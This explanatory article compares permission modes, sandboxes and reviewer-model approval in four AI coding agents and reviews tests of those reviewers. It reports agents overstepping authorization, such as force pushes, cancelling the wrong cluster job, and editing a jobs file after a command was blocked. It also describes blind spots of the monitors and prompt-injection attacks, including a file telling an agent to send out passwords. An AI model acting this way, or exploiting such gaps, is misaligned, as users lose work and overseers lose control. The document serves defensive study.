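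OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes between Codex defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which they can't. A requirements file can list the approval policies and sandbox modes that users may choose. One sample list leaves out the policy of never asking for approval and the full-access mode. If a user selects a forbidden value, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the user. Administrators can also require automatic review, so that users can't choose to approve requests themselves.

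Administrators can use the requirements file to block commands or make Codex ask before running them, but not to allow commands. These rules combine with the user's own, and the strictest decision applies.

Requirements can fail to reach the user. In June 2026, Codex fetched cloud requirements when a Business or Enterprise user signed in, and kept a copy on the machine. If it had no valid copy and couldn't fetch a new one, it continued without them. Administrators can reduce this risk by also installing a requirements file on each machine. OpenAI combines cloud requirements, macOS preferences and local files for its own staff, though it says it does this to keep a consistent baseline while testing different configurations.

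Administrators can choose which run modes employees see in Cursor, and team settings take precedence over individual and project settings. If a team defines instructions for the reviewer, Cursor ignores the instructions in users' and projects' files. Blocking Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the models Cursor uses for review, may also disable model review and leave employees with the allowlist.

In VS Code, an organization can block permission levels, and employees can still see those levels but can't select them. The organization can also set a default level, but employees can switch to another permitted one. When managed settings for GitHub Copilot apply, VS Code disables its Claude and Codex harnesses, which have their own permission systems.

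Even with these settings, an organization still has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Vorwerck reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, introduced Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. The company connected the tool to its customer records, support system and data warehouse, and encouraged employees to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering team, says staff at first had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and Claude Code often rejected commands joined by a pipe. He and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session.

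Magnussen set auto mode not to approve contacting other people, such as by email or Slack. The company also monitors how employees use the agents and has built fairly standard workflows for them. He says that letting everyone build their own workflows without such monitoring would be "very dangerous". Teams working on core intellectual property made the reviewer stricter or more permissive for their work by adjusting its instructions.

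Anthropic published this account as a customer story to promote auto mode, and it includes no count of errors or harmful actions at Garner before or after the change. It is a useful example of how a company can divide approval between a model and its staff, but it isn't evidence that the division made the company safer.

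## Which permission modes do coding agents offer?

Rules and saved approvals cover actions that someone foresaw. The permission mode determines whether any other action runs immediately, waits for the user's approval, goes to a reviewer model or fails. The table compares four coding products in late 2026. "Optional" means that users can turn the sandbox on or off separately from the mode. In most modes, the user's allow rules let more actions run without a check.

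| Product | Mode | Runs without a check | Sandbox | Who reviews the rest | Default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | File reads in the project, read-only commands | Optional | The user | In unattended runs |
| Claude Code | `acceptEdits` | Also edits and common file commands in the project | Optional | The user | No |
| Claude Code | Plan | Reading; edits wait until the user approves a plan | Optional | A reviewer model or the user | No |
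| Claude Code | Auto | File reads, most edits in the project | Optional | A reviewer model | In interactive terminal and VS Code sessions |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk` | The same as manual | Optional | Nobody: the action fails | No |
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Optional | The user, in a few cases | No |
| Codex | Default permissions | Edits and commands inside the project | Yes | The user | Yes, in folders under version control |
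| Codex | Auto-review | Edits and commands inside the project | Yes | A reviewer model | No |
| Codex | Full access | Everything | No | Nobody | No |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Allowlisted calls, sandboxed commands | Yes, for shell commands | A reviewer model | Recommended default |
| Cursor | Allowlist | Allowlisted calls, and sandboxed commands if the sandbox is on | Optional | The user | No |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Every tool call | No | Nobody | No |
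| VS Code (Copilot harness) | Manual permissions | Actions that the user's settings approve | Optional | The user | Yes |
| VS Code (Copilot harness) | Assisted permissions | Nothing | Optional | A reviewer model, then the user | No |
| VS Code (Copilot harness) | Allow all | Every tool call | Optional | Nobody | No |

### Claude Code's six modes

In settings files, manual mode still has the value `default`, although interactive sessions now start in auto mode. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code can also edit files and run seven file commands, including `mv` and `rm`, without prompting, as long as they stay inside the project folder. Anthropic suggests it for people who would rather review finished changes in their editor than approve each one. Claude Code still prompts before writing to protected files and folders, such as `.git` and the shell's start-up file `.bashrc`.

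In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores with shell commands and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user's response to the plan also sets the next mode. One option accepts the plan and starts auto mode, another accepts it but has the user approve each edit, and a third sends the agent back to planning. A user who picks the first option therefore also agrees to let a model review the actions that carry out the plan.

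Plan mode gives less protection in a terminal session that the user started with bypass mode available. In such a session, Claude Code instructs the model not to edit but doesn't enforce the instruction, so any edit the model attempts runs without a permission prompt.

Claude Code's `dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` modes both remove nearly all prompts, but `dontAsk` refuses every call that would have produced a prompt, while `bypassPermissions` approves nearly all of them. The name `dontAsk` is easy to misread because it could describe either behavior.

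Pressing Shift+Tab during a session switches from manual to `acceptEdits` to plan, and then to any optional modes. `dontAsk` is not in this cycle. If both bypass and auto mode are available, bypass comes first, so a user who stops one press before auto mode turns off almost every check. The status bar shows the current mode.

### What bypass mode still stops

Even in bypass mode, deny rules block matching calls, ask rules prompt the user, and the user's hooks can stop a call. Some tools from outside services also need a response from the user, either because their developers marked them as requiring user interaction or because an organization set them to ask.

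Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, which can surprise developers who build their own agents on Claude Code. In Anthropic's example, a developer lists `Read` as the only allowed tool and then selects bypass mode. The agent can still edit files and run shell commands, because the list only approves tools and bypass mode approves the rest. To withhold a tool, the developer has to deny it by name.

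Claude Code also checks for commands that would delete a critical path, such as the user's home folder, the project folder or a top-level system folder. In the terminal, it therefore asks the user before running `rm -rf ~` (which deletes the home folder), even in bypass mode. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so an unattended session can continue. After three of these prompts go unanswered, it refuses further deletions of this kind without waiting, until the user sends a new message.

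Anthropic says that this check can miss some commands and that programs other than `rm` and `rmdir` can delete the same folders. For example, a Python script that empties the home folder could run without a prompt. Since version 2.1.311, users can also remove the prompt by starting Claude Code with a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

Users can enter bypass mode only in a session launched with it enabled. The first time, they must also accept responsibility in a warning dialog. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. These checks make it harder to enable the mode by accident, but they don't limit the agent afterwards. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and warns that it offers no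 protection against prompt injection.

### How Codex separates limits from questions

Codex builds its modes from a sandbox and an approval policy, which users can combine freely. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but can't change them. `workspace-write` also lets it change files in the project folder and temporary folders, with network access off by default. `danger-full-access` removes these limits.

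Under the `on-request` policy, Codex asks for approval when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under `never` it doesn't ask. Under a `granular` policy, Codex asks about some categories of request and automatically rejects the others. For example, it could ask the user before leaving the sandbox but reject requests from external tools.

Another setting determines who answers approval requests. The user answers them by default, but `auto_review` sends eligible requests to a reviewer model instead. OpenAI stresses that this doesn't change the sandbox's boundary. The setting has no effect under `never`, because the agent makes no requests.

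The effect of "never ask" depends on the sandbox. The next table shows three actions under the default sandbox limits, with no exception rules.

| Proposed action | On request, `workspace-write` | Never, `read-only` | Never, `workspace-write` | Never, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Runs | Fails | Runs | Runs |
| Download a new package | Asks | Fails | Fails | Runs |
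| Change a start-up file in the home folder | Asks | Fails | Fails | Runs |

An agent that can't ask for more access has to finish the task within the sandbox or report that it couldn't. It can still do damage there, for example by overwriting uncommitted work with a bad edit. But Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so committed versions survive. Under the same `never` policy with full access, the agent can reach the whole computer and its network connection.

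Full access also switches Codex's default web search from an index of pages that OpenAI maintains to live pages. The index reduces the agent's exposure to hostile text, so a user who removes the sandbox also makes it easier for a planted instruction to reach the agent, unless they change the search setting.

`never` is only as safe as the sandbox. In *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, Vaughan (2026) writes that before version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to a path when Codex couldn't determine whether to block it. Codex now blocks access in that case. Vaughan takes this from another developer's guide, so the evidence is second-hand. If the guide is right, some users who chose `never` with a sandbox had less protection than they had reason to expect.

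Claude Code users who want something similar to Codex's combination of `never` and `workspace-write` need to turn on strict sandbox mode, because bypass mode otherwise approves retries outside the sandbox without a prompt. The match still isn't exact, because the sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in editing tools.

Newer versions of Codex package the sandbox limits as permission profiles. OpenAI supplies three (`:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`), and users can define their own. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists updated documentation for these profiles in version 0.170.0, which OpenAI released on 18 November.

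### Cursor and VS Code

Cursor describes Run Everything as the choice for someone who wants "zero prompts", but it also lists separate protections for browser tools, file deletion and files outside the project. It says these can require approval even in a mode that would otherwise run the action. To find out whether Run Everything will delete a file without approval, a user would have to check the protections in their own settings or test it on disposable files.

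In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project. By default, the agent can read these files without approval, even in the more cautious modes. The setting has no effect in Run Everything mode.

VS Code's permission levels are closer to a scale from asking to not asking. The sandbox is a separate setting, so an agent with "Allow all" can still run its terminal commands inside the sandbox. Microsoft offers it as a preview on macOS and Linux and as an experimental feature on Windows. The sandbox doesn't cover every tool, so when a user combines it with "Allow all", some actions run with neither a prompt nor a sandbox.

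The products also differ in what they do after a reviewer model rejects an action. With Assisted permissions, VS Code asks the user. Cursor lets the agent try another approach, but if the agent decides the action makes sense anyway, Cursor asks the user. Claude Code tells the agent why the action was blocked and adds the action to a list where the user can approve it. It goes back to prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A Claude Code user who doesn't look at that list may not notice that the agent has spent several steps working around a block.

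An agent can also stop to ask what the user wants, and a permission level doesn't necessarily affect such questions. Microsoft offers a separate agent mode, Autopilot, that approves every tool, retries after errors and answers blocking questions automatically. If the agent asks which of two databases the user meant, the automatic answer may let it continue with the wrong one. In an experimental version, a second model judges after each turn whether the agent has finished the task.

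### How the defaults changed in 2026

In March 2026, VS Code added a permissions menu that let users choose between prompts and no prompts. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) dates the release to 9 March and lists the three levels as Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. GitHub (2026) said Autopilot lets agents approve their own actions. Microsoft has since added Assisted permissions as an option between the two, but new sessions still start with manual permissions unless the user or an organization has chosen otherwise.

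Cursor made larger changes to its modes. On 22 May it deprecated Ask Every Time. New users can no longer choose that mode, but they can get the same behavior if they know to select Allowlist and leave the list empty. A week later, Cursor released Auto-review as the recommended default.

Anthropic followed on 7 August with *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. On 7 August it also stopped charging users on these plans for the reviewer model's extra work, which removed one reason to stay with manual mode.

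At first, Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to turn auto mode on themselves. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change. Version 2.1.283 then extended the new default to every plan and provider. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans during the following week.

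The new default doesn't apply to every session, so two people with the same version of Claude Code can start in different modes. If the user has saved a different starting mode, Claude Code keeps it, although on some plans it asks once whether to change it. Claude Code starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available, for instance because the user selected an older model or Anthropic has temporarily turned the feature off.

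Codex kept its default but removed its most cautious approval policy, `untrusted`. Under that policy, it automatically ran only read operations known to be safe and asked before running other commands, even those that the sandbox would have contained. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) records the removal in a test release on 20 August. In *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Crosley (2026) tried the old setting five days later in version 0.149.1, and Codex stopped with an error. An error is better than a silent change to another policy because users who relied on `untrusted` find out at once.

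Vaughan presents the removal as part of hardening Codex's permissions, but that description fits the sandbox fix better, since the removal leaves users with fewer prompts. Vaughan suggests replacing some of the lost prompts with ask rules for commands such as `git commit` and `git push`. Crosley recommends `read-only` with `on-request` for the most cautious setup. With these settings, Codex asks before it edits files or runs commands, much like Claude Code's manual mode.

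By November 2026, Claude Code and Cursor steered new users toward a reviewer model, while Codex and VS Code still sent approval requests to the user by default. All four still let users approve most actions by hand, but Cursor and Codex no longer had a named mode for this, so users had to combine settings.

### When nobody can answer a prompt

Developers also run agents from scripts, on a schedule or in continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that run when someone changes a project. If no one is there to approve an action that needs approval, the product has to refuse the action, pass the decision to another program or model, or let the action run.

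Claude Code's `-p` option handles a request without an interactive session. Since version 2.1.302, these runs start in manual mode unless the user has set another mode. During these runs, Claude Code denies by default any call that needs approval, unless a rule, a hook or a program supplied by the developer approves it. In earlier versions, some of these runs could start in auto mode, for example on a third-party cloud provider. A script that worked before an update might therefore fail after it, so setting the mode in the script is safer.

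`dontAsk` is stricter than manual mode in such a run because Claude Code doesn't consult the developer's approval program. The mode also refuses calls that match an ask rule and stops the agent from asking the user questions.

Suppose a nightly job has an agent update a project's third-party packages, run the tests and fix whatever breaks. With `dontAsk` and allow rules for `npm update`, `npm test` and file edits, the agent can do most of this work. If it then tries to push the result to the shared server, Claude Code refuses, and the developer finds the changes on the machine in the morning. In auto mode, the reviewer model would by default allow a push to an ordinary branch of the same repository, and in bypass mode the push would run without review. An unnecessary refusal delays the update by a few hours, but a faulty push could break the project for colleagues who start work before the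 developer.

In an interactive Claude Code session, auto mode goes back to prompting the user after repeated blocks. A non-interactive `-p` run usually has no way to show those prompts, so Claude Code skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue. A long run can therefore keep going well after a step it depends on has become impossible.

For CI jobs in Codex that only need to inspect code, OpenAI lists the `read-only` sandbox mode with the `never` approval policy. Jobs that change files can use `codex exec`, the command for unattended runs, with `workspace-write`. Older scripts often used the `--full-auto` flag, which kept the sandbox on. Vaughan reports that OpenAI has removed the flag in a test version, so scripts that still contain it will fail once the change reaches the regular release. A developer might replace it with full access because the names sound alike, which would remove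 the sandbox from a job that could run inside it.

Unattended jobs also open projects that nobody has reviewed. According to Releasebot, since version 0.169.0 `codex exec` has disabled a project's own configuration and tool servers in untrusted folders, even if the script allows file changes there. The developer has to add `--trust` to enable them.

A permission mode can also apply to subagents, which are agents that the main agent delegates parts of a task to. In Claude Code, subagents inherit bypass mode from the main session. Anthropic warns that subagents may have different instructions from the main agent and may be less constrained in their behavior, so a developer who gives the main agent full access also gives it to agents whose instructions they may not have read. The release notes for Codex 0.170.0 include a fix for a related bug in which child threads lost their existing sandbox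 restrictions.

### Agents that work on another machine

Cursor's run modes apply only to local agents. Its cloud agents never ask for approval. Each cloud agent runs on its own temporary machine, so a command that deletes the home folder deletes files there rather than on the user's laptop.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for Codex cloud. A setup phase first installs what the project needs, using network access and any passwords or keys the user has configured for this phase. Codex removes these secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. A hostile instruction in the project's files could still make the agent write bad code, but by default the agent would not have those secrets or a connection for sending them out.

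A separate machine without these precautions protects less. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials. The container protects the rest of the computer but not the secrets inside it.

Anthropic's cloud sessions offer a choice of modes. If a settings file selects bypass mode or `dontAsk`, the session ignores that selection and starts in the mode shown in its menu.

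VS Code applies "Allow all" to sessions in a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, including sessions that run on the user's own computer. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the files the user has open, but it doesn't restrict the agent's access to the home folder or the network. An agent in a local worktree therefore runs commands with the user's access and without prompts, unless the user or an administrator has turned on the sandbox.

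## How does a second model approve actions in place of the user?

In a model-reviewed mode, a second AI model judges from the conversation and the proposed action whether the user wanted that action. Allowlists, which compare text, and sandboxes, which limit what a command can reach, don't check this. The second model may allow a force push in one session and block the same command in another. It can also mistakenly block harmless actions or allow dangerous ones.

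### From proposed action to verdict

Claude Code's auto mode settles many actions without calling the reviewer model. Anthropic lists the steps in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides:

1. The user's rules. Deny, ask and allow rules apply as usual, apart from the broad allow rules that Claude Code suspends in this mode.
2. Safe tools and project edits. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder run at once.
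3. The reviewer model. Nearly everything else goes here, including most shell commands that change something, web requests and calls to outside services.

A few actions skip steps in this order. Edits to protected files, for example, go to the reviewer even if an allow rule matches them. Ordinary project edits don't go to the reviewer, because Anthropic wanted to avoid delaying routine coding and reasoned that users can check edits through version control.

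In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer works in two stages. A fast stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers "block" or "allow" with a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces). If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, a reasoning stage reviews the same material and reasons in writing before giving the final verdict. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the model can reuse most of the processing from the fast stage. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slower reasoning stage, which takes more compute, runs only for doubtful cases.

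Under its prompt, the reviewer must judge an action by what it would do, however it is worded. It must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a user who asks "Can we fix this?" hasn't authorized a fix. The reviewer checks the action against a list of block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's request.

After a block, the agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". Claude Code also instructs it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses until the user approves an action when prompted. Users can't change these limits, which Anthropic describes as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached a limit, but it now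 lets them continue, which weakens the backstop.

The review can fail, for example when a request times out. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it.

The reviewer also checks tasks that the agent delegates to subagents. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task that the user never requested would look authorized. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, because hostile text may have misled the subagent. If it finds a problem then, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top.

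### What the reviewer can't see

In most sessions, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, regardless of which model the user has chosen as the agent. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except file reads and searches) and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of tool calls.

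Hostile text usually enters a session through tool results. Anthropic gives the example of a file with instructions to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The reviewer never reads the file, so the text can't mislead it. If the agent tries to follow the instructions, the reviewer sees an attempt to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, which is enough reason to block the action.

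A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. An attacker has to evade the scan or make the agent ignore the warning, and then get the agent to propose an action that the reviewer classifies as requested by the user.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with different inputs. When the reviewer also saw the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the reviewer. The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions when it couldn't see the user's messages, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

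Without the results of tool calls, the reviewer lacks information that a person at the screen would have. When the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the reviewer can read the script, because writing it was a tool call, but it may have only the name of a script that was already in the project. Before commands that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the reviewer whether there is any. Users can also install a hook that adds notes for the reviewer to the result of a tool call.

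### "Cancel my job"

For example, in a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user of a shared computing cluster told the agent "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one whose name seemed closest, and tried to delete it.

Suppose the agent proposes `scancel 4812`, which cancels a job on the cluster. No saved rule matches the command, and it is neither a read-only action nor a file edit, so it goes to the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's three words and the command but not the list of jobs, so it can't tell whether the agent found the number 4812 in the list or made it up, or whether the job belongs to a colleague.

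The fast stage should flag the command as destructive. The reasoning stage then has to determine whether "my job" covers job 4812. The user authorized canceling one of her own jobs, but the agent chose which one, and the prompt treats the agent's choices as unauthorized, so the reviewer should block the command. If the agent asks which job she meant and she answers "cancel job 4812", the same command can run because her message names both the action and the target.

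If the user had only one job on the cluster, the block was unnecessary, and she had to answer a question because of it. A reviewer that could read the list might have avoided the block. By default, the agent may also delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session without asking.

### What the first tests found

Anthropic tested both stages in March on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
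|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. It reviews only actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can't catch one that the fast stage missed.

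Anthropic calls the reviewer's 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which an agent tried to do something dangerous. But the sample has only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is roughly 9% to 30%, and it accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

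The product has also changed since the test, when Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer and the default rules were different. The original rules, excerpted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch. By November, the default rules allowed them. Approving the same push could therefore have counted as a miss in March and as a correct decision in November.

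In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the agent proposes a force push. The reviewer identifies the force push as destructive but allows it because the user's request seems to cover it. In other cases, the reviewer treats the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

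Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Making the reviewer better at detecting danger wouldn't necessarily help, because the reviewer had already detected the danger in these cases. An approval must now name both the action and what makes it dangerous, which addresses this mistake directly, though the March figures can't be used to judge how well this requirement works.

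Anthropic says that a 17% miss rate is much better for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its later comparison with 1,053 paid testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

False blocks matter too, even at a low rate, because they accumulate over a session. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto, a company that sells software to small businesses, found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. Two Gusto employees told Vorwerck that the blocks they saw were well judged, which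 is some evidence against that explanation, but they were speaking in a customer story that Anthropic published.

### Vague requests and similar targets

Tests by outside researchers have been harder on auto mode. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of chore: deleting old branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests named the target exactly, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, with similar targets nearby that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

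The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

Part of this comes from the exemption for project edits, which auto mode doesn't review. The researchers simulated the cluster with files in the project folder, such as `jobs.json`, and when the agent couldn't find the normal command for a task, it often edited these files instead. In one traced example, the reviewer blocked a command to cancel the wrong job, but an edit that removed the same job from the file ran without review. 51 unauthorized changes got through as unreviewed file edits.

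Editing a local file wouldn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster, so the 81% probably overstates the danger there. The exemption matters more in projects whose files control live systems, which is the case Ji and colleagues have in mind.

The reviewer let through 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions that reached it (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%). For job cancellation, the type of request in Anthropic's example, it blocked 15 of the 30 unauthorized actions it reviewed.

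The reviewer caught commands with many targets more often than commands with a single wrong target, although differences between the chores explain part of this. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reacts to how many targets a command has instead of checking whether the user authorized each one. A reviewer that can't see tool results would struggle to check this, because a command that cancels a colleague's job looks just like one that cancels the user's own.

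Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also ran each request only once, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and had another Claude model label the actions. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 44. The test therefore doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in daily use, but it does show that the reviewer shouldn't be relied on when a vague request has several plausible targets. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, so the reviewer made little difference overall.

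### Narrower and smaller reviewers

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, judges only actions that need approval, mainly because they would go beyond the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Auto-review therefore wouldn't normally check a bad edit inside the project folder, and neither would Claude Code's reviewer. Auto-review also doesn't check destructive shell commands that the sandbox permits, whereas Claude Code's reviewer does.

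Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% resembles a false-positive rate, if the employees were right to approve every request. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because OpenAI counted only requests for approval. Across all actions, including those inside the sandbox, OpenAI's denial rate was 0.07%.

OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer correctly denied. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, so the reviewer missed 9.7%. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which missed 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and 9.7% falls inside the uncertainty range for Anthropic's figure.

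The reviewer's recall was 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2% when the tests also included attacks that deleted or tampered with data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that the researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision. If so, part of the gap reflects a disagreement about what counts as dangerous. The post gives no case counts, so readers can't calculate an uncertainty range.

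Auto-review also receives more of the session. In May 2026, OpenAI said that its reviewer typically received tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. In the cluster example, the job list might show such a reviewer that job 4812 belonged to someone else. The extra material would also include any hostile text in the results and any argument the agent made for its own action. Anthropic's reviewer did worse with this material, but a different model with different instructions might not.

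Cursor uses a small, fast model to review actions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku as a substitute. Cursor sends the reviewer the proposed call, the user's current request and any custom instructions. The reviewer can also open and search files on the user's machine without changing them. If the agent proposes `python tidy.py`, the reviewer can read `tidy.py` before deciding, even if the file existed before the session began. Cursor admits that its reviewer makes mistakes but gives no error rates in its documentation.

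| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions except reads and project edits | Requests for approval, mainly to leave the sandbox | Shell, web and external tool calls that are neither allowlisted nor sandboxed |
| Reviewer model | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
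| Tool results | Removed | Included | Can read files itself |
| After a denial | The agent tries another way; prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The agent tries another way or asks; the turn ends after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent tries another way, or the user decides |

A Codex user can override a denial by selecting the action from a list. This permits one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

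### Harm that the command doesn't show

A reviewer that reads only the command and the conversation can't judge the code that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks to test this problem. In each one, the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, where only the tool's code differs.

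With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent's commands. In one task, the user asked for `make migrate`, a project command that updates a database. The reviewer allowed it, and the command also dropped three tables. On a separate set of 682 tasks, in which the danger was often easier to see, the share that ended in harm fell from 19.7% to 14.8%.

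The researchers got these figures by running the official program with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the figures don't describe the product Anthropic ships. Auto mode also may not account for the whole difference, because the runs without approval used a different harness.

Wu and colleagues propose Caper, a system that runs each command before anyone approves it. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated machine where the agent works, runs the command there without network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the other set.

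The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-tool tasks, which favors their system. But the same models performed far better with the report than without it, which supports the researchers' explanation that auto mode fails on these tasks more because it lacks information than because it is too lenient.

Their results also bear on Cursor's choice to let the reviewer read files. In one variant, the reviewer predicted a command's effects from the files the command referred to, without running anything. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it instead received a report of what had actually happened, it blocked only 1.0% of them, and harm was 7.8%. So a reviewer that reads a script may spot a danger, yet still fail to recognize when a script is harmless. Cursor's reviewer uses a different model and instructions, so its rates could be quite different.

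Running commands in advance also has limits. Caper can't undo a request that has already reached another server, so it blocks network access during the trial. A malicious program could also detect the trial and act harmlessly until it ends. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

An attacker looks for actions that the reviewer will misjudge, so error rates from ordinary work are weak evidence of how well it handles attacks. Anthropic has published two outside tests that used deliberate attacks, both in its August announcement.

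Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The held-out attacks are good evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that the changes also work against new attacks.

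Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic studied while making its changes, so they may slightly overstate the improvement. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% applies only to these attacks, which were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted.

Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which compared July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. The company wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as theft of private data or financial fraud.

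| Product and model | Reviewer model on | Reviewer model off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

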